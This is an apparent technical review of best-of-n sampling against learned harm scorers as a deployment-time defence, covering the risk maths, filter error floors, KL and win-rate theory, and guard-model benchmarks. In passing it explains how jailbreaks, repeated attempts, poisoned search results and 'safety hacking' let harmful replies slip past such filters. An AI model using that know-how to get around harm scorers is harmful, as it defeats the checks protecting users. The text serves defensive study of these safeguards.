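# Best-of-n sampling against a learned harm scorer as a deployment-time defense

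## What best-of-n selection against a harm scorer is

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several replies to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the reply with the best score. If the score measures harm, the method becomes a safety measure. It keeps a harmful reply from the user as long as the model also wrote a less harmful one and the scorer gave that one a better score. The operator adds this step at deployment without changing the model.

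The base model writes n replies, called candidates, and the system chooses one. The harm scorer is a second model that has learned from examples to rate how harmful a reply is.

### One prompt, many replies

The method works only because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A different pick early on, such as "Sure" instead of "Sorry", can lead to a completely different reply.

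This randomness also affects whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, across four temperatures and five random seeds, and another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures and some from noise in the labelling model, but even with the temperature fixed at 1.0, five runs produced different labels for roughly 13% to 24% of requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, so these figures overstate how often responses vary on topics such as weapons.

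Drawing more replies to a request can turn up rarer harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards). A learned harm classifier also judged these replies. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 draws, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Testing a model once per prompt is therefore not enough to show that it is safe. The result is more encouraging for best-of-n, because harmful replies to many of these requests are rare, and a few more draws would very probably have supplied a harmless alternative.

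### The procedure

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set the method out as a five-line algorithm, and it hardly needs more. With a harm scorer in place it runs as follows:

1. The user's prompt $x$ goes to the base model.
2. The base model writes n candidates, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each from scratch and without sight of the others.
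3. The harm scorer gives each candidate a harm score $h(x, y_i)$.
4. The system returns the candidate with the lowest harm score and discards the rest.

With n = 1, this is ordinary sampling. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) assumes that candidates are sampled independently, as in step 2, so its analysis does not cover search methods such as beam search, which build replies piece by piece and drop weak ones along the way. Step 4 only chooses among the existing candidates, so if all n are harmful, plain best-of-n returns a harmful reply.

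An invented example shows the steps at work. A user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop. The base model writes four candidates, and two scorers rate them from 0 to 1. (The helpfulness column can wait.)

| Candidate | Harm score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blast an air horn at the dog through the fence | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2. Keep a log of the barking and talk to the neighbour | 0.04 | 0.78 |
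| 3. Decline to answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4. Toss the dog some grapes whenever it goes quiet | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A system that sampled only one reply would have told the user about the air horn. Best-of-4 on the harm score returns candidate 3, a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful. The hypothetical scorer failed to detect that candidate 4 is dangerous, since grapes can poison dogs.

### Two kinds of scorer, and what a score stands for

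A harm scorer is either a classifier or a preference model. A classifier labels replies as harmful or harmless, usually with a score that can be read as a probability. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models of this kind. A preference model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or an AI has marked the better one, and it gives higher scores to the kinds of replies that tend to be preferred.

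A classifier's 0.71 has a meaning by itself, whereas a typical preference model's scores are meaningful only in comparison, because the gap between two scores encodes how likely a judge is to prefer one reply to the other. A preference model therefore suits ranking and a classifier suits a cutoff, though an operator can set a cutoff on either. The direction of the scale also varies. The harmlessness preference model in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), built at the AI company Anthropic, gives lower scores to more harmful replies, the reverse of the table above.

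Any scorer's output is an estimate. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the proxy score, which a learned model computes, from the true score, which is the actual quality or harm that the proxy is meant to measure. Best-of-n selects a response using only the proxy score. In the grapes example, the proxy harm score is 0.10, but the true score is much higher.

Nobody can look up the true score. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the people attacking the model decide which of two replies was worse. Larsen's results give some idea of how much depends on the choice of proxy. Two language models with the same labelling instructions agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both had labelled, but the share of requests on which Llama 3.1 8B responded inconsistently was 32% using one model's labels and 27.3% using the other's.

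### Three designs

An operator can combine a base model and a harm scorer in at least three ways, which people often confuse with one another.

**Ranking by harm score** is the procedure above, which selects the candidate scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues used a version of it in an early test against human attackers. They drew 16 candidates, ranked them with their preference model and showed the attacker the two that scored as least harmful. They had trained the preference model on judgments of helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help, as candidate 3 does. A baseline in *Saffron-1* (2025) is closer to pure harm scoring. Llama 3 8B writes the candidates, and a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scores them for safety.

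The system can use the harm score only as a filter, a method Wachi and colleagues call constrained best-of-n. It discards every candidate whose harm score fails a threshold, then returns the remaining candidate that a second scorer rates most helpful. If no candidate passes, the system abstains by returning a refusal or a fixed message.

In the example, a harm cutoff of 0.3 removes the air horn and leaves three candidates, from which the helpfulness scorer picks the grapes. Wachi and colleagues call this outcome safety hacking, meaning that the returned reply passes the learned filter but is still unsafe. A stricter cutoff of 0.05 also removes the grapes, and the user gets candidate 2, the sensible answer. The design can therefore do better than ranking by harm alone, which picks the refusal here, but it relies on two imperfect scorers instead of one.

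Some systems combine the two scores instead of using a hard cutoff. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank candidates by helpfulness minus a multiple of harm, and use a small set of prompts to choose that multiple.

In single-reply filtering, the base model writes one reply, a classifier checks it, and the user gets a refusal if the check fails. This is not best-of-n, since there is nothing to choose between, but it is the natural alternative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. Its classifiers check the reply as the model writes it, together with the user's prompt, so they can catch a reply that looks innocent out of context. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Anthropic also launched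 Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

If the first reply drawn is harmful, the single-reply filter can only block it, so the user who asked about the barking dog gets a refusal because the air horn reply came first. A system with four candidates can offer a different reply. That is clearly better for the dog question, but it may not be for a request about nerve agents, where the operator wants a refusal anyway and gains little from a second attempt at an answer. The single-reply filter also lets the user read the reply as the model writes it, whereas best-of-n has to finish and score whole replies before it can show any of them.

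### Where the method came from

The technique was first used to improve text quality, not to block harm. Papers have called it reranking, sample-and-rank and rejection sampling, and these names mostly refer to the same thing. Best-of-n jailbreaking, despite its similar name, is an attack in which the attacker tries randomised versions of a request until one gets a harmful reply.

An early use of best-of-n with a learned scorer appears in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better and trained a preference model on the answers. Their main method then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that its output scores higher. As a simple alternative "requiring no training", they drew between 8 and 512 summaries from an unadjusted model and kept the one with the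 highest score. This also gave them an easy way to compare scorers. They used each scorer to choose from larger and larger sets of summaries and checked whether people still liked the winners. Selection on ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality, stopped helping sooner than selection on their preference models, and at a lower level of quality.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-n selection a central method. It used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The team drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that a preference model ranked highest. For the largest model, human judges preferred the best of 64 to the same model's single answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same preference model. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help, particularly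 on the web, where a model can visit more sites and then judge what it found. These results show that selection with a general preference scorer can change a model's output substantially, but they don't show that selection can change how harmful the output is.

Harm became a selection criterion with the dialogue systems of 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that took its sample-and-rank step from an earlier chatbot, Meena. The pre-trained model drew 16 candidates and ranked them by likelihood and length. The team then trained the model to rate replies for safety and quality, using labels from crowdworkers, so that one network both wrote the candidates and scored them. Since the network had already processed each reply while writing it, a rating took only a few extra tokens. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a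 threshold and ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which making sense counted three times as much as being specific or being interesting. Wachi and colleagues analysed the weak point of this filter-then-rank design four years later. The LaMDA team reported significant gains in safety, but they had also retrained the model on 800,000 turns of dialogue selected by the same scorers, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the filter.

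DeepMind's Sparrow blended its scores. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had it write eight candidates per turn, four directly and four after a web search. A preference model rated each candidate, and a rule model estimated the probability that it kept to each of a list of rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". The candidate with the highest combined score went to the user:

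$$R = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\mathrm{avg}}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{k} R_{\mathrm{rule}_i} \right)^{1/k}$$

$R_{pr}$ is the candidate's preference score, avg is the average preference score on a set of validation examples, and $R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule $i$ of $k$. The first factor is ½ when the candidate's preference score equals the average and approaches 1 as the score rises. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Of the variants tested, reinforcement learning combined with this reranking did best, both on human preference and on resistance to people trying to make the model break a rule.

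With a geometric mean, a candidate that almost certainly breaks one rule can still outscore one that breaks none, whereas a filter on each rule would reject the first. Sparrow's training used 23 rules. A candidate with a 0.01 probability of following one rule and certain to follow the other 22 has a rule factor of $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, its preference factor is about 0.73 and its total score is about 0.60. A reply that certainly follows every rule but has an average preference score gets only 0.50.

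## How drawing more candidates changes the chance of a harmful reply

Suppose for now that the harm scorer never makes a mistake. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the harmful share, meaning the probability that a single reply from the base model is harmful. Best-of-n then returns a harmful reply only if all n candidates are harmful. The base model writes them independently, so the probabilities multiply:

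$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = p^n$$

If each candidate has a chance $p = 0.3$ of being harmful, drawing four cuts the chance of a harmful reply from 30% to $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. If a jailbreak raises $p$ to 0.95, 16 candidates still leave a 44% chance, and 64 leave about 4%. Each extra candidate multiplies the remaining risk by $p$, so it removes 70% of that risk in the first case and only 5% in the second. Reaching 0.8% takes 94 candidates at $p = 0.95$ and 480 at $p = 0.99$. The method therefore helps least against the prompts that work best for an attacker, unless the system can abstain when every candidate is harmful.

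The formula assumes that the scorer ranks harmless replies ahead of harmful ones. A scorer that ranked at random would leave the risk at $p$, and one that ranked backwards would raise it to $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 76% for $p = 0.3$ and $n = 4$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that someone could jailbreak a model by running best-of-n with an adversarial score.

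### When the candidates resemble one another

The harmful share $p$ applies to a single prompt, so putting an average over many prompts into $p^n$ underestimates the chance of a harmful reply. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its replies to harmful requests. If every request had a 5.9% chance of full compliance, best-of-4 with a perfect scorer would return a fully compliant reply about once in 80,000 requests. If the model always complied with 5.9% of requests and never with the rest, best-of-4 would not lower that share. The real data fall between these cases, but the model was consistent on about two thirds of the requests, so much of the data resembles the second case.

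The same mistake occurs in mathematics, where more candidates are drawn to find a correct answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them. Calculating from the solve rate measured on each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B helps less than one might hope, because it tends to fail on the same problems (the two models' solve rates have a correlation of 0.80).

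Near-identical candidates are one reason that $p$ ends up close to 0 or 1. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 factual questions and grouped them by meaning, using overlap in wording as a rough test. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. The draws are still independent, so $p^n$ still holds, but the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If that answer is harmful, $p$ might be 0.99, and the chance that all 16 candidates are harmful would be $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, so drawing 16 gives little more protection than drawing one.

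How often this happens varies widely between models. Liu found a single group on 28.5% of questions for the aligned version of Qwen3-14B, 1.0% for the version without alignment training, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Raising the temperature hardly helped, since 38% of questions still collapsed at a temperature of 1.5. Liu attributes the collapse to preference training, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds strong convergence already after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Both studies used ordinary questions, so neither measures how similar the replies to a harmful request are.

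In some systems, the candidates are not independent. If a system runs one web search and writes all its candidates from the results, a poisoned page can make every candidate harmful. Suppose $p = 0.3$, and the four candidates are effectively copies of a single draw half the time and independent otherwise. The risk with a perfect scorer is then $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 0.8\%$, or about 15%, nearly 20 times the 0.8% that the formula gives. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it produces the same reply n times, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

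### A filter that makes mistakes

Real harm scorers do make mistakes. Take a filter that passes 5% of harmful replies and 95% of harmless ones. Write $f$ for the first rate and $t$ for the second. One draw is harmful and passes with probability $pf$, and it is harmless and passes with probability $(1-p)t$. The harmful share among replies that pass is

$$\kappa = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)t}$$

The harmful share of passed replies, $\kappa$, does not depend on the number of candidates. With a filter that is 95% accurate, $\kappa$ is $0.025/0.5$, or 5%, at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.95$, a draw has a 0.0475 probability of being harmful and passing, and the same probability of being harmless and passing, so $\kappa$ is 50%. We call $\kappa$ the filter floor because drawing more candidates cannot bring the harmful share below it.

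This filter divides the odds that a reply is harmful by 19, whatever they were before. A jailbreak with $p = 0.95$ has odds of 19 to 1, which the filter reduces to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of harm. To lower the floor to 1% on that prompt, a filter that still passed 95% of harmless replies could pass only about one in 2,000 harmful replies.

Wachi and colleagues call this share contamination and prove an upper bound on it. For a filter that gives a yes or no, the bound is the filter's overall error rate divided by the probability that a reply passes. Here the error rate is 5% for both prompts, but the jailbreak lowers the pass probability from 0.5 to 0.095. The bound therefore rises from 10% to 53%, while the true contamination rises from 5% to 50%. An operator who knows only the filter's average accuracy can't tell what share of the replies it passes are harmful.

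Adding a second scorer lowers the floor only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent filters like this one would divide the odds by 361 and bring the floor at $p = 0.95$ back down to 5%. If both miss the same replies, the floor stays at 50%. On questions from a mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. He also states that a majority vote makes things worse exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones.

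If the system ranks candidates by harm score instead of applying a cutoff, the chance of a harmful reply approaches the harmful share among the very best-scored replies as n grows. Iyengar derives this for any kind of score. That share can be much lower than $\kappa$, or higher than $\kappa$, depending on whether the scorer's worst mistakes get its best scores.

### Answering more often and refusing less

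Suppose a system draws n candidates, returns a random one of those that pass, and refuses if none does. Let $s$ be the probability that a single reply passes, the denominator in the formula above. At least one candidate passes with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so

$$P(\text{harmful reply delivered}) = \kappa\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr)$$

Iyengar proves the same formula for correct answers, with the share of correct answers among accepted ones in place of $\kappa$. Stopping at the first reply that passes gives the same probabilities and saves some draws. The outcomes for the two prompts, in percent, are:

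| Candidates | Harmful / harmless / refusal at p = 0.5 | Harmful / harmless / refusal at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 / 47.5 / 50 | 4.75 / 4.75 / 90.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 / 89.1 / 6.3 | 16.5 / 16.5 / 67.1 |
| 16 | 5 / 95 / 0 | 39.9 / 39.9 / 20.2 |
| 64 | 5 / 95 / 0 | 49.9 / 49.9 / 0.2 |

With $p = 0.5$, drawing 16 candidates instead of one seems worthwhile, because the user gets a harmless answer 95% of the time instead of 47.5%, and the risk of harm only doubles. A perfect scorer with 16 candidates would have left a risk of about 0.0015%, so nearly all the remaining harm comes from the filter's mistakes. Under the jailbreak, going from one draw to 16 raises harmful deliveries from 4.75% to about 40%, and harmless answers rise by exactly the same amount. A single draw was safe mostly because the system refused about 90% of the time, and each extra draw makes a refusal less likely.

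The gain in harmless answers may be worth little, because the rare harmless replies to a jailbroken request are often the base model's own refusals, which are no more useful to a user than the system's fixed message. Ranking the passed replies by helpfulness, instead of picking one at random, can push the harmful share above the filter floor.

The best number of draws depends on how bad a harmful reply is compared with how good a harmless one is. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this for programs, using unit tests as an imperfect filter. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to returning no program, and as low as −8 to a faulty program that passed its tests. Even with free computation, the best number of tries was often below 10. For weak models it was sometimes zero, which means it was better not to try.

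The optimal number of draws is small but nonzero because the system handles a mix of easy and hard prompts. On any single prompt, the formula favors drawing as many candidates as possible if an average passed reply is worth having, and refusing at once if it isn't. Across a mix, easy prompts mostly get a passing reply in the first few draws, so later draws go increasingly to hard prompts, where a reply that passes is more likely to be bad. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about programming tasks, and it applies directly to jailbreaks.

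In an invented mix of prompts, half have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.95$. A harmless reply scores 1, a harmful one −4 and a refusal 0. With the same filter, the average score per prompt is 0.116 for one draw, 0.146 for two and 0.134 for three. With seven or more draws, the system does worse than one that refuses every prompt. An operator who could tell the two groups apart would beat the two-draw average by drawing many candidates for the first group and refusing the second.

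### An attacker who tries again

All of these figures describe a single request, and an attacker can send many. If each attempt has a residual risk $h$ of getting a harmful reply past the defense, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-h)^k$$

With $h = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The 0.8% chance from the start of this section, with a perfect scorer and four candidates, rises to 56% over 100 attempts. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 10% over 100 attempts, the operator needs $h$ to be about 0.1%.

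Retries inside the system help this attacker. Over ten requests with the jailbroken prompt at $p = 0.95$, a system that filters one draw per request has a 39% chance of letting through at least one harmful reply. With sixteen draws per request, that chance rises to over 99%. The operator is in effect doing some of the attacker's retrying, which matters most where a limit on requests is meant to slow the attacker down.

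The independence assumption is less plausible here than it was for candidates. An attacker who resends a prompt that the model reliably refuses will keep failing, so using an average $h$ over many prompts overstates the chance that repeating one prompt eventually works. But an attacker can change the prompt, and needs only one that works.

### Win rate and KL divergence

The formulas so far treat harm as either present or absent, but many scorers grade it. Research on best-of-n mostly uses two numbers to describe how selection affects graded scores, and both apply to any scorer. Here, a higher score means a better reply, so harm scores have their sign reversed.

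The win rate is the probability that the selected reply outscores a fresh reply from the base model, with a tie counting as half. If ties never happen, it takes one line to work out. Draw n + 1 replies, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best of the lot, and best-of-n wins whenever the best one is among its n. The win rate is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

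The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of replies. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the base model writes reply $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ for the probability that best-of-n returns it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The KL divergence from the base model is the average, over the replies the system returns, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each reply. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Researchers like to keep it small because, according to Beirami and colleagues, a small value implies that the system keeps most of the base model's capabilities.

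To get a formula, replace each reply's score by its percentile $u$, the share of the base model's replies that score lower. This leaves the ranking alone, and the base model's own percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n candidates fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The base density is 1, so the ratio inside the logarithm is $nu^{n-1}$ too. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$, which gives

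$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the win rate is 80%, 94% and 98.5%, and the KL divergence is 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17. The ratio $nu^{n-1}$ is never larger than n, so best-of-16 cannot make any reply more than 16 times as likely as it is with a single draw, however bad the scorer is. A kind of harm that appears once in 10,000 replies can therefore rise to at most 16 in 10,000.

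A high win rate doesn't mean the returned replies are safe. At $p = 0.95$, a perfect graded scorer gives best-of-16 a 94% win rate, yet 44% of the replies it returns are still harmful. These harmful replies often win because the reply they are compared with is worse. The win-rate formula is also based on the scorer's own score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study wins by the true score instead. They measure a scorer's error by how often it picks the wrong one of two typical replies, and prove that with a well-chosen n, best-of-n gets essentially the best win rate that such a scorer allows. If n is too large, the true score of the returned reply can fall again.

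Both formulas assume that no reply comes up twice and that no two scores tie. Papers long quoted the KL formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, as is the win-rate formula $n/(n+1)$. Their counterexample is a model with two possible replies, each with probability ½. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better reply almost every time, so the KL divergence levels off at $\log 2$ (about 0.69) and the win rate at 75%, while the KL formula keeps growing without limit. If every individual reply has probability at most $\delta$, the KL formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is nearly exact for long, varied answers. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose by n = 20.

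The upper bound on KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is often loose for harm scoring. Suppose the model declines a request with the same stock sentence 20% of the time, and the harm scorer ranks that sentence best. As $n$ grows, best-of-n returns that sentence almost every time, so the KL divergence levels off at $\log 5$, about 1.6, and the win rate at 90%. A scorer that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" has a similar effect because it creates ties. If a single reply is harmful with probability $p = 0.95$, the scorer makes no mistakes, and ties are broken at random, then at $n = 16$ the KL divergence is 1.01 instead of 1.84 and the win rate is 75%.

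Beirami and colleagues show that redrawing until a reply passes a cutoff gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$ and a win rate of $1 - s/2$, where $s$ is again the probability of passing. With $s = 0.095$, the KL divergence is 2.35 and the win rate is 95%. Best-of-n reaches a win rate of about 96.5% at the same KL divergence, so it departs slightly less from the base model for a given win rate. But redrawing raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

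### The tilted policy

An operator who wants high scores without moving far from the base model can ask for exactly that, by looking for the distribution $q$ that maximizes the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The solution is the exponentially tilted policy ("policy" is the field's word for a distribution over replies):

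$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 0.25$, a reply that scores 0.5 higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that this is the optimum. The objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $q = \pi_\beta$.

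Nobody can sample from this policy directly because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, the system would have to add up the scores of every possible continuation to choose even the next token. Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, so it is useful to know how closely it approximates the policy.

When scores are percentiles, best-of-n has a KL divergence very close to that of the tilted policy with the same average score. Best-of-4 has an average percentile of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 0.636, compared with 0.617 for the tilted policy. Khalaf and colleagues narrow the gap with a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random for each prompt. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the tilted policy with the same average score.

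*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, when scores never tie, best-of-n exactly equals a tilted policy if and only if the density of the scores rises exponentially up to a cutoff. This amounts to scoring each reply by the logarithm of its percentile $u$, written as a fraction. The tilt then multiplies the reply's probability by a factor proportional to $u^{n-1}$, as best-of-n does. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) also finds that best-of-n is essentially a tilted policy after an order-preserving transformation of the score.

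For general scores, the theorems cover long replies. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two distributions converge as replies get longer, if the tokens are independent and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to tokens that depend on earlier ones. Both results require n to grow exponentially with the length of the reply, so they help explain why the two methods behave alike but guarantee little about best-of-16. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation for finite n, also under strong assumptions, in which $\beta$ is roughly proportional to the spread of the scores divided by $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Under its fuller formula, increasing n from 16 to 1,024 only about halves $\beta$.

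Best-of-n can differ greatly from a tilted policy when there are few distinct replies. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers a model with three possible replies, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, the difference remains large until n is about 50. At n = 10, best-of-n returns the best reply 40% of the time, the middle one 54% and the worst one 6%. A tilted policy that returns the best reply equally often returns the middle one only 18% of the time and the worst one 42%. This happens because best-of-n depends only on the replies' rank, so it moves almost all the probability off the worst reply, much of it to a reply that scores barely better. The tilted policy depends on the size of the score difference, so it keeps those two replies close to their original proportions.

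## How harm scorers are trained, where they err and how they hold up under attack

The harm scorer's error rates set the filter floor. They depend on how its developers trained it and on the text it judges. A scorer that almost never errs on ordinary replies can still fail within half an hour when someone deliberately looks for its mistakes.

### Two ways to train a scorer

A preference model is usually a language model that its developers have altered to output a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. The standard recipe, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set it out, assumes that a judge's choice between two replies to the same prompt follows the Bradley–Terry model:

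$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training makes the judge's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For a pair with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, that means lowering the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score the same. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, which corresponds to an 88% chance that the judge prefers it, and rises to 2.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points lower.

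The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change it. A score of 1.5 could therefore belong to a safe reply to one prompt and a dangerous reply to another, which is why a preference model suits ranking better than a cutoff. When both replies in a pair are harmful, the model learns only which is worse.

A classifier learns from individually labelled replies. If it assigns a reply probability $q$ of being harmful, its loss is $-\log q$ when the reply is harmful and $-\log(1-q)$ when it is harmless. For a harmful reply, the loss is 4.6 at a score of 0.01 and almost zero at 0.99.

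Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that their developers adapted to score harm. They write a short verdict, and the probability of the "unsafe" verdict serves as the score. According to Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) in *HaloGuard 2.0*, Llama Guard follows an instruction that lists the risk categories to check and was trained on collected examples labelled by annotators, while ShieldGemma was trained on synthetic examples. Both judge a finished reply. HaloGuard 2.0, a small open model from Astroware, updates its estimate after every token, so a system can cut a reply off partway. Best-of-n scores whole replies, so it can use either kind of scorer.

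### Choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold for a filter is a fixed number. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests a guard model with confidence thresholds of 0.5 for flagging prompts and 0.8 for flagging replies.

Choosing a fixed threshold doesn't show how many users will be refused needlessly. Anthropic's researchers instead choose thresholds based on how many refusals they cause. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set theirs so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. For an earlier system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits on false alarms. One limit allowed false alarms on at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn requests.

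Tuning a threshold on the test data makes a scorer look better than it is. Lenin and colleagues found that tuning a separate threshold for each benchmark inflated their average score by about three points. A deployed system could not use such thresholds, because requests don't come labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

### Scores on current benchmarks

Among tests of preference models, RewardBench 2 is the closest to best-of-n, since a scorer must pick the one correct reply out of four. Its safety part has 450 prompts. All 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list got at least 88% of these right, and the best got 96.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same models scored only 35% to 66% on following precise instructions. Larger models did not always do better on safety. An 8-billion-parameter preference model from Skywork scored 96.7%, ahead of much larger general models acting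 as judges, such as Claude Opus 4 (89.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.1%).

These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because in every safety item the correct reply is the one that does not comply with the request. A scorer that always ranked refusals first would get full marks, but it would also pick a refusal for the user with the barking dog.

Guard models, as the field calls classifiers of this kind, do worse on their own benchmarks. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful replies that the model flags). It runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if both are high. Lenin and colleagues compiled these F1 scores on replies in English:

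| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response | WildGuardTest | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 62.9 | 52.6 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
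| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 96.4 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

The scores in the last row may be somewhat inflated, because the HaloGuard team chose its thresholds on these benchmarks and built part of its training data around the model's errors on them. When the team picked the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the average dropped only slightly, to 83.3, but that check does not rule out inflation from the training data.

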